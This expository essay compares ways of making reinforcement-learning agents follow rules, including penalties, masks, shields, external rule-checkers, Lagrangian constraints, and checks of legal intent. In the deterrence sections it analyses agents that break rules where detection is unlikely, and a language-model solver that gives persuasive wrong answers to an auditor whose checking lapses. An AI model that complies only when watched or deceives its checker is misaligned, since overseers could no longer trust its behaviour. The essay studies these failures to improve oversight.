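# Learning legal behaviour from an external rule-checker, compared with penalties and hand-coded constraints

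## How an agent can be given a rule

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. The score measures how well the program does its task, but most tasks also have rules. For example, a chess program must move its bishops diagonally, and a delivery vehicle must follow the traffic code. A designer has three broad ways to make a program follow such rules. She can subtract points for each violation, write a component that blocks forbidden actions before they take effect, or have an external rule-checker judge the program's actions during training, so that it learns from those judgments what it may do. Does a program trained with a rule-checker follow the rules in situations it has not met, and does it follow them better than programs that are penalized for violations or blocked from committing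 them?

"Legal" here can refer to the rules of a game or the law of a state. An illegal move in a game usually fails, so a bishop moved illegally stays where it was. State law forbids actions that can succeed and are often profitable.

### States, actions and rewards

The usual vocabulary comes from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* by Sutton and Barto (2018). Its opening chapter describes a learner, called the agent, that senses the state of its environment, acts, and receives a single number called the reward. The agent's only objective is to maximise the total reward over the long run, so an action with a low immediate reward can still be the right one. The policy is the function that picks an action in each state. In current work, it is usually a neural network that computes a score for every available action and converts the scores into probabilities.

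Nobody tells the agent which actions are correct, so it has to try them, including new ones, and training makes the actions that led to high total reward more likely. The chapter contrasts this with supervised learning, in which a supervisor provides examples labelled with the right answer. An agent that learns a prohibition by trial and error will normally break it first. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little trained an ordinary learner to shop in a simulated supermarket, and early in training it could commit more than 50 violations in one episode (one attempt at the task).

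Suppose a robot carries parcels from a depot to a customer. Its state is its position and whether it holds a parcel. It can move one block north, south, east or west, or wait. It earns 20 points for a delivery, loses 1 for every block it drives, and loses none for waiting at the depot. Mill Lane is a one-way street that runs north, from the customer towards the depot. The lawful route to the customer is 10 blocks long, so the trip scores 10. Driving south down Mill Lane, against the traffic, takes 4 blocks and scores 16. If training on this reward succeeds, the robot will drive down Mill Lane.

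### Four ways to keep the robot out of Mill Lane

A penalty is a negative reward for a violation, and the designer sets its size. If the agent loses 5 points for each wrong-way trip, the shortcut still scores 11, compared with 10 for the lawful route. Any penalty above 6 makes the lawful route better. Designers often have to find the right size by experiment. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) tests penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for each invalid action by agents trained to harvest resources in a small strategy game.

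A mask is a list of forbidden actions whose probability the program sets to zero before the agent chooses. At the top of Mill Lane the list has one entry, "south". Huang and Ontañón work through a case with four equally likely actions, each at 0.25. The program overwrites the network's score for the forbidden action with a huge negative number, such as minus 100 million, and the other three actions come out at 0.33 each. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, write the general case with an indicator ν(s, a), which is 1 if action a is valid in state s and 0 if it is not. With z_a for the network's score for action a, the masked policy is

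π(a | s) = ν(s, a) · exp(z_a) / Σ_b ν(s, b) · exp(z_b).

The robot now cannot enter Mill Lane from the top, however much it would gain. The masked action also contributes nothing to the gradient, which training uses to adjust the network.

A mask that checks only the next move can still let the robot enter a place it cannot leave legally. Suppose a narrow alley, with no room to turn or reverse, opens off a lawful street, and its only exit is the wrong end of a second one-way street. The turn into the alley breaks no rule, so the mask allows it. A shield uses a model of the environment to block actions likely to lead to a violation, so it blocks this turn. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), the designer writes the rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "next", and adds a coarse model of how the environment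 can behave. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game against the environment and computes the set of states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions that are sure to keep the agent inside that set.

One worked example is a 100-litre water tank. Water can flow in at up to 2 litres a second, and an opened valve must stay open for at least three seconds. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve once the level is above 93 litres, before any overflow occurs. The guarantee depends on the model being accurate, so the proof would no longer apply if the real inflow could reach 4 litres a second.

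Masks and shields are constraint layers, hand-written components that block forbidden actions when the agent acts. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts these layers by how they change the action. Some replace a forbidden action with a fallback, such as waiting. Others substitute the nearest permitted action, which suits a steering angle better than a choice of street. Masking removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses.

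All of this assumes that the designer can write the rule down. Suppose she has no map of the one-way streets, but the city's traffic office has one, and its server checks the robot's log after each trip and returns "permitted" or "forbidden". The server is a rule-checker, which is a program, model or person outside the agent that judges whether an action or course of action is permitted. Many papers call a rule-checker an oracle. A robot that learns from these verdicts without ever receiving the map is a checker-trained agent.

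De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, formalise the restraining bolt, named after the device that restricts droids in *Star Wars*. In one of their examples, a robot serves refreshments at a party, and an outside authority requires exactly one drink and one snack for each guest, and no alcohol for minors. The robot can sense where guests are, but not their ages. The bolt evaluates the whole sequence of events, using features that the robot lacks, and adds reward when the sequence satisfies the specification. It also signals to the robot how far the specification has progressed, since otherwise the robot could not behave differently before and after serving someone. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an agent can learn to conform, as far as possible, without receiving the features in which the authority states the rule. But a robot that cannot detect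 age can at best learn which guests, or which places in the room, to avoid when serving alcohol, which is of little use at the next party.

### Where the rule sits and what the verdict does

Methods for giving an agent a rule differ in where the rule is kept and how the verdict on an action is used. The rule can be in the designer's code or in an external checker. The verdict can change the reward, block the action, or serve as a label for the agent to predict. Either location can be combined with any of these uses, as the delivery robot example shows. Papers tend to present the methods as rivals on a single list, which conflates the two differences.

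| | Verdict changes the reward | Verdict blocks the action | Verdict is a label to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the designer's code | Code subtracts 7 points for driving south on Mill Lane | A mask removes "south" at the top of Mill Lane | A coded street map labels each move, and the network learns to predict the labels |
| Rule in an external checker | Each "forbidden" from the traffic office costs 7 points | The office's server refuses the move before the robot makes it | The network learns to predict the office's answers |

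An experiment that compares a coded penalty with a checker that blocks actions changes both the source of the rule and how its verdict is used, so its result cannot show which change mattered. Huang and Ontañón's comparison is cleaner because its penalties and masks are both based on the same game's rules about which units a player may command. The main difference is how the verdict is used.

Whether to block an action and what the agent should learn from the block are also separate decisions. Krasowski and colleagues list four ways an agent can learn after a layer overrides its choice. It can learn as though its own choice had produced the result, which conceals the intervention from it, or it can do so with an added penalty. It can also learn from the safe action that replaced its choice, or from both the penalty and the safe action. In their experiments, on balancing a pendulum and stabilising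 a simulated quadrotor, adding a penalty for each intervention improved training. Even with a penalty, the layer has to stay in place after training. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a shielded agent punished for unsafe choices may still have some of them in its final policy, and an agent that receives the ordinary reward after each correction has no reason to stop making them.

An agent can also be trained to predict what a rule allows. Zabounidis and colleagues train one network with several outputs. One output chooses actions under a mask, and another learns, by supervised learning, to predict which actions the mask would allow. When the true mask is no longer available, the predictions can replace it. The label is the same whether a violation would have earned 6 points or 600, so in principle the reward does not distort the prediction. But the prediction does not restrict the agent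 unless another component uses it to do so.

A verdict used as reward, by contrast, is mathematically a penalty. Write R for the task reward, V for a verdict that is 1 if the conduct was forbidden and 0 otherwise, and λ for the number of points at stake. The agent then maximises the total of

R − λV.

This expression is the same whether V comes from a line of the designer's code or from the traffic office. The textbook's chapter on the formal framework, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, always treats the computation of reward as external to the agent, and one of its examples is a robot that gets a negative reward "when somebody yells at it". Rewarding compliance, as the restraining bolt does, instead of penalising violations changes little. If each trip ends in exactly one verdict and later rewards count in full, a bonus of 7 for a lawful trip ranks the routes in the same order as a penalty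 of 7 for an unlawful one.

The main differences between a rule-checker and a hand-coded penalty are who states the rule and how much of it the verdict covers. The designer's line of code covers Mill Lane, while the traffic office's verdict can cover every street. If the office judges whole trips, it can also cover rules that no single move breaks, such as a limit on hours of driving. Scheutz and Little's simulated supermarket has twelve monitors, for matters ranging from shoplifting to blocking the exit, and in one task a single formula turned their findings into a reward of minus 50 for each violation. This breadth is useful only where the checker judges correctly, which is much harder for real law than for a supermarket simulation. Someone must also still choose the size of the penalty, because a verdict of "forbidden" doesn't specify it. De Giacomo and colleagues note that their authority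 needs to know the order of magnitude of the agent's ordinary rewards before it can scale its own. The designer avoids the problem of setting a penalty only if the verdict does something other than change the reward.

### What it would mean to have learned the rule

A robot that avoids Mill Lane after a thousand verdicts about it from the rule-checker may have learned very little that applies elsewhere. "Generalisation" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own test.

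The easiest test keeps the rules the same but changes the situation, for example by putting the robot in a different district with one-way streets in other places. The robot fails if it has linked the prohibition to map coordinates, but may pass if it has linked it to the road sign. Scheutz and Little's method extracts permitted and obligatory actions from demonstrations, and they say that what it learns in one shop may not transfer easily to a shop with another layout.

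In a checker-free test, researchers switch off the checker or constraint layer used in training and observe how the agent behaves without it. Huang and Ontañón ran one by training agents with a mask and then evaluating them without it. This is the only way to find out whether a masked or shielded agent's policy has learned the rule, because the layer prevents violations whether or not it has.

A held-out rule is a rule that was not checked in training. For example, the robot might train on verdicts about one-way streets and red lights, then encounter a bus lane in the test. The test is fair only if the robot can observe something that marks the new rule, such as a sign or a written instruction, because otherwise it could comply only by luck.

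The last test gives the agent a strong incentive to break the rule. Suppose a bridge closes and the lawful route grows from 10 blocks to 20. A lawful delivery now scores 0, while taking Mill Lane still scores 16. A penalty of 7, which was ample before the closure, leaves the violation ahead by 9 points, so a robot that keeps learning from its scores will learn to take Mill Lane. Experiments on the rules of games seldom test this case. Zabounidis and colleagues assume in their analysis that an invalid action is always worse than some valid alternative. That is plainly right for opening a door that is not there, but it is wrong for one-way streets when the lawful route is long enough, as it is here.

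### Two errors

An agent can fail a rule in two ways. It commits a violation when it takes an action or course of action that the rules forbid. Over-restriction occurs when it avoids actions that the rules allow, as when the robot, after enough penalties, also refuses to drive north on Mill Lane.

Some methods are over-restrictive by design. The verifiers Krasowski and colleagues describe never pass an unsafe action, but may reject safe ones. Scheutz and Little's learner treats every action it has not observed as forbidden. In a task that involved fetching a shopping basket, it inferred that only one move was lawful in 278 of the 349 positions where it had a decision to make. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that many of the moves it ruled out may have been slower rather than unlawful. Over-restriction can also be unintended. Zabounidis and colleagues found that agents that had tried to descend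 stairs where there were none became less likely to descend at a real staircase.

Most reports of compliance count violations, but an agent that does nothing also commits none. If the penalty for Mill Lane is 100 points, a robot early in training, still wandering and sometimes fined, does best by waiting at the depot, where it scores 0 and breaks no rules. Huang and Ontañón found nearly the same behaviour. On their 10-by-10 map, agents with no penalty made about 193 invalid choices of unit in a game of at most 200 steps. Agents penalised 1 point per invalid action made none, averaged over four training runs, but they also harvested nothing and finished with a score of 0, while masked agents scored 40. Here only the task score distinguishes an agent that works within the rules from one that does nothing, and even the task score doesn't reveal an agent that does its job but avoids half the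 lawful streets. To detect that, an experimenter has to put the agent where a permitted but unfamiliar action is the best available, and see whether it takes it.

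## What the theory says penalties, masks and verdicts teach

Reinforcement learning trains a policy using a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each of the network's parameters would alter the expected reward. After each batch of experience, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that raises expected reward. Masks, penalties and verdicts produce different gradients, so we can use the mathematics to predict much of what a policy can learn from each.

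### What a mask leaves untaught

In the four-action example of Huang and Ontañón, masking one action raised the probability of each of the others from 0.25 to 0.33. The same example shows what happens to the gradient. The agent makes one decision and earns 1 point whatever it does, and the network starts by giving every action a score of 1.0. Suppose there is no mask and the agent picks the first action. The gradient for that action's score is 1 minus its probability, and for each other score it is minus that action's probability, all multiplied by the reward of 1. The four numbers are

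0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25,

so the update makes the first action more likely and the others less likely. If a mask forbids the third action, the same choice produces

0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33.

The third number is zero because the program has overwritten that action's score with a constant. The agent behaves the same way whatever score the network computes for the forbidden action, so training has nothing to correct. After this update, the network still scores the forbidden action at 1.0, which is now higher than its scores for the two permitted actions the agent did not pick.

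Huang and Ontañón prove that training with a mask is sound even though the mask sits outside the network. The policy gradient theorem, the standard result behind this kind of training, requires the action probabilities to be differentiable with respect to the network's parameters. In any given state, a mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked probabilities are too, and the theorem applies. The proof covers the network and the mask together, so it doesn't guarantee anything about how the network behaves without the mask.

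A careless implementation of masking can appear to teach the prohibition, but its updates reflect only that the agent never takes the forbidden action. In what Huang and Ontañón call naive masking, the program draws the action from the masked probabilities but computes the gradient from the unmasked ones. When every choice earns a point, the gradient for the forbidden action's score is −0.25 after each choice, so the score falls. If every choice lost a point instead, the gradient would be +0.25 and the score would rise.

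The score in a state can change even if the gradient there is zero, because the network uses the same parameters in every state. On most streets in the delivery robot's district, driving south is lawful and brings the robot closer to the customer, so training raises the score for "south" on those streets and may well raise it at the top of Mill Lane too. The mask stops the robot from ever driving south at that corner, so no experience there can bring the score down again. If the mask were removed, the robot could be more likely to enter Mill Lane than an untrained robot. Both masking papers report that agents did much worse after the experimenters removed the mask.

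### How a penalty spreads to permitted actions

A penalty does change the policy, but because of the shared parameters, it can also discourage an action in states where that action is legal. Suppose the robot has one more action, "hand over the parcel", which works only at the customer's door. Early in training, before it has found the door, the robot tries to hand over parcels in the street, gains nothing or is penalised, and becomes less likely to try again. By the time it reaches the door, it may have nearly stopped using the action.

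Zabounidis and colleagues call this valid action suppression, and their Theorem 1 (March 2026) bounds it. They assume that the network represents each state s as a list of numbers, its features φ(s), and scores action a by multiplying each feature by its weight in a list w_a and adding the results. Suppose the robot's features are "carrying a parcel" and "at a door", with values (1, 0) in the street and (1, 1) at the door. Lowering the first weight for "hand over" by 0.1 lowers that action's score by 0.1 in both places. If the features at the door were (0, 1), the update would not change the score there.

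The theorem has two conditions. One is a dominance gap: in every state the agent visits, the invalid action is worse than the best valid action by some margin. The other is feature alignment, which means that the features of the unvisited state overlap with the average features of the visited ones, with more weight on states where training pushes the action down harder. The n actions start out equally likely. If s* is a state the agent has not yet reached, and a is valid there but invalid everywhere the agent has been, then after T updates

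π_T(a | s*) ≤ exp(−K) / n,

where K is the total amount by which those updates have lowered the score of a at s*. The n in the denominator comes from the fact that the changes to all the scores in a state add up to zero, so whatever a loses, the other actions gain.

Zabounidis and colleagues use Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, so each action starts with a probability of about 0.023. With K = 5.5, exp(−K) is 0.0041, and dividing by 43 gives a probability of about 0.0001. An agent reaching its first staircase would then choose to descend about once in 10,000 opportunities. The measured fall in Craftax was about this large.

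None of this requires an explicit penalty. In Craftax, an invalid action has no effect and earns no reward, which is enough to make it worse than a useful one. A penalty widens the gap between them, so K grows faster. A "forbidden" verdict from the traffic office does the same if the robot loses points for it.

The mechanism is convincing, but the theorem's dominance condition is too weak for its proof. The condition only requires the invalid action to be worse than the best valid action. The proof needs it to be worse than the average of the policy's current actions, because the gradient compares it with that average. Suppose the robot stands at a corner with three equally likely choices: handing over the parcel there, which is invalid and worth 0, or taking one of two streets, worth 1 and −10. The average is −3, so training makes the invalid action more likely even though it is worse than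 the best valid one. The invalid action is more often below average late in training, when the policy mostly picks good actions.

The bound also guarantees only a slower decline than Zabounidis and colleagues describe. They call suppression exponential in the number of training steps, but the bound is exponential in K. Each step adds to K an amount proportional to the action's current probability in the visited states, so K grows more slowly as that probability falls.

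The theory also assumes fixed features. A real network adjusts its features throughout training, and Zabounidis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not analyse how this changes suppression. They do measure the overlap between states in trained networks and find it substantial.

A common remedy is entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus to the objective for spreading choices more evenly. As an action becomes rare, the bonus pushes its probability back up. A larger bonus protects rare actions better, but the agent then spends more of its training on useless ones. Zabounidis and colleagues argue that the bonus stops the probability from falling below

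exp(−r_max / (β(1 − γ))),

where r_max is the largest reward, β is the weight on the bonus and γ is the discount factor, by which the agent multiplies rewards for each step of delay. With β = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and a largest reward of 1, all ordinary settings, the exponent is −10,000, so this floor is zero for any practical purpose. The argument for it also has a gap, since it relies on the bonus at s* itself and the agent collects no bonus in a state it does not visit. Any protection has to come through the shared parameters, from states where the agent still occasionally tries the action. A mask avoids the problem altogether.

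### What a label adds

A mask thus protects permitted actions and teaches the policy nothing about forbidden ones, while a penalty teaches the prohibition too broadly. Using the verdict as a label is a way around both problems. Go back to the four actions and give the network a second set of outputs that predict whether each action is permitted, all starting at 0.5. With the standard training objective for yes-or-no predictions, the gradient for each output is the label minus the prediction:

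0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5.

One visit to the state has taught the network something about all four actions, without the agent having to try any of them. A penalty gives direct information only about the action the agent took.

A predictor can still forbid legal actions. Zabounidis and colleagues take their labels from states the agent has visited. If "hand over the parcel" was forbidden in all of them, a network that always predicts "forbidden" for that action fits the data perfectly. They suggest that learning to predict validity will separate the features of valid and invalid states even before the agent reaches a valid one, such as the door. Their theorem does not cover the predictor, and it is hard to see how the network could learn the difference without an example of each kind. Masked training helps in practice because it keeps the action likely enough for the agent to use it when it reaches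 the door.

### A penalty is a price

Suppression concerns actions that are pointless wherever they are forbidden. A violation that pays calls for a different calculation. Let g be the number of points the agent gains by breaking the rule, q the probability that the checker catches it, and c the penalty. On average, a violation is worth g − qc more than compliance, so the penalty deters an agent that maximises reward only if

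qc > g.

Suppose breaking the rule on a second one-way street would save the delivery robot 3 points, and the traffic office sees half of its trips. The penalty must exceed 6 points to deter the violation. At 7 points, the expected penalty is 3.5, so the lawful route is better by half a point. Then a road closure adds 12 blocks to the lawful route, and the saving, g, rises to 15 points. The expected penalty is still 3.5, so breaking the rule is now better by 11.5 points, and deterring it would require a penalty above 30.

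A penalised agent that has learned its reward function perfectly, and generalises it perfectly to the new situation, breaks the rule. A real network that has stopped learning may still keep to the lawful route, because training lowered the score for entering that street and the score does not reflect how much the closure has changed. Such an agent complies only because it fails to apply its reward to the new case, so a more capable agent could be more likely to break the rule.

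A penalty can also fail to deter even when the average chance of detection is high enough. Suppose the office watches some streets on 90% of trips and others on 10%, for an average of 50%. With g = 3 and c = 7, the penalty deters wherever q is above 3/7, or about 0.43. If the robot can tell the streets apart, it will obey on the watched ones and break the rule on the rest. Wrongful penalties weaken deterrence too. If the office also fines lawful trips with probability f, the penalty deters only when (q − f)c > g. With q = 0.5 and f = 0.1, a penalty of 7 no longer deters a violation that gains 3 points.

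The economist Gary Becker applied this reasoning to crime in 1968. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a pair of language models. A solver answers questions and has some incentive, left over from ordinary training, to give a persuasive wrong answer. An auditor decides how often to have the answers checked. The solver's incentive to behave has the form qc − g. When the final judge makes mistakes, the penalty is multiplied by the rate at which the judge condemns bad answers minus the rate at which it condemns good ones. A judge that condemns 80% of bad answers and 30% of good ones therefore has half the deterrent effect of a perfect judge.

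The result on imperfect enforcement comes from letting the auditor learn too. Suppose the auditor earns 10 points for catching a bad answer, loses 5 for auditing a good one, and loses 1 for every audit. If the solver behaves 60% of the time, the expected value of an audit is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 − 1 = 0, so the auditor has no reason to audit more or less. The solver has no reason to change when the audit rate q times the penalty c equals g. With g = 3 and a penalty of 6, that happens when the auditor checks half of the answers. Doubling the penalty to 12 lowers the equilibrium audit rate to a quarter, while the solver still behaves 60% of the time. At this equilibrium, a heavier penalty reduces auditing but not violations.

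Agarwal and colleagues note that this equilibrium is generally unstable, so two learners may not settle there. In one of their training runs, with fixed rewards for both models, the auditor almost entirely stopped checking as correct answers became common. One remedy they propose is to send a random share of unflagged answers to the judge, so that the chance of detection never reaches zero. The penalty still has to be large enough to be a deterrent at that chance. All of this matters for any checker that learns from rewards of its own, but not for a traffic office that inspects a fixed share of trips regardless of what it finds.

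### Adjusting the price until violations fall

The designer can avoid choosing c by stating how many violations are acceptable and letting the training program find the price. The formal setting is a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the usual model of states, actions and rewards, and the constrained version adds a cost, here the number of violations, with a limit d. The agent should

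maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R is the expected total reward under policy π and J_C is the expected total cost. Among the policies that respect the limit, the best is the one that earns the most.

Most methods solve this with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty size λ that changes during training. The agent maximises R − λV, as it would with a fixed penalty, and after each round the program updates the multiplier:

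λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d)),

where C is the measured rate of violations and η is a step size. The multiplier rises while violations exceed the limit. When they are below it, the multiplier falls and training can concentrate on the task again, as *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains. Its final size shows how much reward the agent gives up to reduce violations.

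On Mill Lane before the bridge closure, for example, the shortcut gains 6 points and the office sees every trip. The limit is one violation in ten trips, so d = 0.1, and η = 2. The multiplier λ starts at 0 and the robot takes the shortcut on every trip, so C = 1 and λ rises by 1.8 a round. After four rounds λ is 7.2, and the robot switches to the lawful route. Now C = 0, and λ falls by 0.2 a round until it drops below 6. The robot then takes the shortcut for one round, λ rises by 1.8 again, and nine lawful rounds follow. From then on, the robot breaks the rule in one round out of ten, which is exactly the limit.

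If the bridge closes and the gain rises to 16, the robot goes back to the shortcut, but the violations push λ above 16 within about six rounds, and the one-in-ten pattern returns. With a fixed penalty of 7, the robot would have kept taking the shortcut. So the constraint can adapt to a larger gain if the updates continue, but only after some violations.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for this approach over fixed penalties wherever a requirement is not negotiable. In one of their examples, the task is to minimise cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) below some limit between 0 and 1. The right answer is the point where sin(x) equals the limit. Adding a fixed penalty of c · sin(x) never gives this answer, because as c rises past 1 the minimum jumps from x = π/2, which breaks the limit, to x = 0, where cos(x) is larger than it needs to be.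 A multiplier with suitably damped updates finds the right point. Fixed penalties can also require much more training. To train a network with half of its parameters set to zero, a search over penalty sizes took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method needs one.

They also have an argument about accountability, which I find more important for rules than the mathematics is.

Anyone can test whether a stated limit is met, and relaxing it is a visible decision. A designer can also relax the rule by lowering a penalty coefficient, but that change can pass for routine tuning.

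The robot's ten-round cycle exposes a weakness in the method. At every value of λ other than 6, the robot's best policy is to take Mill Lane on every trip or on none. Only the sequence of policies meets the limit without wasting the allowance, so a designer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets one extreme or the other. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem with a patrol that must spend at least a third of its time at each of two sites and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. Flipping a coin at every step to choose between the two available moves solves the task. No fixed set of rewards for the three places reliably produces that policy, because the agent either neglects a site or, when the rewards balance exactly, scores no better with the coin flip than with any other policy.

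Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train a policy that takes the current multiplier as an input, and they keep updating the multiplier while the agent acts. They prove that the long-run average then meets the limit with probability one, and that the reward comes close to the best possible. Updating the multiplier requires measuring violations, so this guarantee does not cover an agent whose checker has been switched off.

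Even with the checker running, the guarantee limits the average number of violations, not the number in each case. A limit of one violation per ten trips allows one on every tenth trip, ten on one trip in every hundred, or a robot that obeys everywhere except in one neighbourhood. That may be acceptable for a budget of fuel or wear, but an authority that forbids serving alcohol to minors is unlikely to accept a low average.

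Meeting a limit of d = 0 would close the gap, because violations cannot be negative and so can average zero only if there are none. However, the proof by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues does not cover this case, because it assumes that some policy stays strictly below the limit. With d at zero, the multiplier also can never fall, because C − d is never negative. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, tested limits on the units that a team of agents could lose in simulated StarCraft battles. With equal amounts of experience, none of the three methods they compared met a limit of zero casualties, and their own method met 5 of the 12 looser limits. When they used a fixed penalty that weighted casualties five times as heavily as reward, the agents avoided combat and won no battles.

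The average also describes only the conditions under which it was measured. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a constraint satisfied on training data may not hold on new data. If the designer freezes the robot's policy and the bridge closes the following week, the multiplier gives no more protection than a fixed penalty.

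## What a checker of real law would have to decide

The calculations so far take the checker's verdict as given. That is reasonable for one-way streets, because the traffic office needs only a map and the robot's log to identify a violation. In this section, "legal" refers to the law of a state. Much of that law depends on facts that a log of movements does not contain, such as what caused an accident or what the agent meant to do.

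### Six kinds of law

*What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques* (Ashton, 2021) sorts laws by how they refer to an agent's states and actions. Ashton cautions that he wrote the list as a computer scientist, not a lawyer.

The simplest laws restrict a vehicle's state, such as its speed. A car in a town must stay below 30 miles an hour, and a speedometer reading is usually enough to check whether it did. Even these laws can have exceptions. A solid line down the middle of the road generally rules out overtaking, but a driver may be allowed to cross it to get past a stationary vehicle.

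Some laws forbid an agent from causing a state that can also arise without its involvement. For example, the UK's financial regulator prohibits trading algorithms from creating or contributing to disorderly market conditions. Markets often become disorderly for other reasons, so a checker that returned "forbidden" whenever they did would train the agent largely on events it had no part in. Research on physical safety seldom has this problem, because a dangerous state, such as a drone being above a volcano, is usually dangerous however the agent got there.

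Careless driving is defined by a sequence of actions, and the driver commits it even if those actions have no lasting effect. Causing death by careless driving requires both such a sequence and a resulting state, the death. Inchoate offences, such as attempted murder or possessing drugs with intent to supply them, concern harm that may never happen. Some offences also depend on a state of mind. Murder requires that the killer wanted the death or caused it as a side effect of something else he wanted, while lesser offences require only recklessness or negligence.

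The table shows what a formal statement of each kind of law has to express, according to Ashton.

| Kind of law | Example | Events over time | Probabilities | Causes | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Speed limit | No | No | No | No |
| Caused state | Disorderly market | Maybe | Maybe | Yes | No |
| Sequence of actions | Careless driving | Yes | No | No | No |
| Actions and state | Causing death by careless driving | Yes | Maybe | Maybe | No |
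| Inchoate | Attempted murder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Maybe |
| Intent | Murder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each column adds a requirement for the checker: a record of past states and actions, a forecast, a causal model, and an account of what the agent was trying to do. In the fourth row, the "maybe" under causes looks too weak, because a court can't convict a driver of causing a death without deciding what caused it.

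### Three tasks

Ashton divides the work into encoding the law in machine-readable form, determining whether behaviour is legal, and training a policy that stays within the law. Encoding is most advanced for rules about time, which designers can write in temporal logic, as Alshiekh and colleagues do for their shields. Researchers have extended this logic to probabilities and causes, but in 2021 Ashton knew of no extension that could express intention.

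For determination, he imagines a function that takes in behaviour and returns "legal" or "illegal". What matters is how much the function must take in. For a speed limit, the current state is enough. For careless driving it needs the whole history,

h_t = (s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, …, s_t),

where s and a are the states and actions at each step. For an attempt, it also needs the agent's policy, because the verdict depends on what the agent would have gone on to do. For an offence of intent, it may need the agent's reward function as well, or the agent's own estimates of how valuable each state is.

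The third task requires the agent's policy to take the history as an input, because a robot in its first hour of driving can be in the same place, with the same parcel, as one that has reached its legal limit of hours. The restraining bolt's progress signals meet the same need. Ashton adds that the agent needs a model of its environment, including a causal model, to plan and to foresee which states its actions will bring about.

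That last requirement is less certain for an agent trained by a checker. If the checker works out the causes and returns a verdict after every trip, the agent can learn what tends to accompany a "forbidden" verdict without its own causal model. In an unfamiliar situation, however, those same things may no longer accompany the offence. So an agent can probably manage without Ashton's causal model while the checker is running and the situations are familiar.

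### Two traders with the same orders

Intent is the hardest of these matters to decide, as a practice called spoofing shows. Suppose a trader places orders to buy 20,000 shares at just below the current price. Other traders see the apparent demand, and the price rises by 2 pence. She sells 1,000 shares at the higher price, earning an extra £20, and then cancels the buy orders.

She may have had two clients, one who wanted to buy 20,000 shares if the price was low and one who wanted to sell 1,000. Once the price rose, the first client lost interest. Another trader might send the same messages at the same times but have no buyer and plan from the start to cancel. Ashton cites US law that defines spoofing as placing orders with the intent to cancel them. Under that definition, only the second trader has broken the law.

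A checker given only the orders must return the same verdict for both traders. If half of the traders who produce this log are spoofing, the best prediction a network can learn from the log is a 0.5 probability of spoofing. A penalty based on the verdict cannot meet the earlier condition for deterrence, (q − f)c > g, where q is the chance of punishing a violation, f the chance of punishing lawful conduct, c the penalty and g the gain from the violation. Here q and f are equal, so the left-hand side is zero however large the penalty. A large enough penalty would stop the agent from placing and cancelling large orders at all, but that would be over-restriction, because honest traders cancel orders too.

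If the trader is a program, the checker can restore the moment after the orders went in and rerun the policy many times with different market movements, which no regulator can do with a person. A program meant to buy the shares will let some of the orders go through when the price stays low, whereas a spoofing program will cancel them before anyone can fill them. In an earlier paper, which he summarises here, Ashton proposed that an agent directly intends a state if its action foreseeably causes that state and the agent desires it. The checker can also look for evidence of that desire, because many reinforcement learners estimate the future reward they can expect from each state. A spoofing program would assign a low value to actually owning the shares.

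Neither method is conclusive. Many learners have no explicit model of the consequences of their actions, so it is unclear what they foresee. A program might have learned only that sales go better after large buy orders, and that cancelling those orders soon afterwards improves its results. Whether this amounts to intent is a legal question, and Ashton notes that lawyers have deliberately left intent undefined.

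O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) are less worried about this difficulty. In *Law-Following AI*, they point out that courts already infer people's intentions from outward evidence. For an AI agent, that evidence could include its instructions, how its developers shaped its behaviour, the reasoning it wrote out before acting, and measurements of its internal workings. More than forty scholars discussed the question at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), they split evenly on whether a human mental state is a fact about inner experience or whatever best explains a person's behaviour. For AI systems, most preferred the second view. On that view, the rerun test would be a sensible way to establish intent. Many remained sceptical of attributing mental states to AI systems at all.

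Judging intent from the policy also makes training harder, because each update changes the policy. A log of orders that counted as spoofing on Monday may no longer count by Friday, if the updated agent would have bought the shares. The checker's earlier labels therefore go out of date, and after each update it has to re-examine the agent as well as its orders.

### An adviser for doubtful cases

No one has built a checker that can do all this. The burden would be smaller if the agent called on the checker only when in doubt. In *Law-Following AI 1*, O'Keefe (2022) sketches an agent that can consult a legal expert system called the Counselor, which could be a human lawyer but would in the long run be at least partly automated. If an action is clearly illegal, the agent does not take it. If the action may be illegal, the agent gives the Counselor all the relevant information, receives an opinion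 on the expected legal consequences, and weighs them against the benefit to the person it works for. If the action is neither clearly nor possibly illegal, the agent goes ahead.

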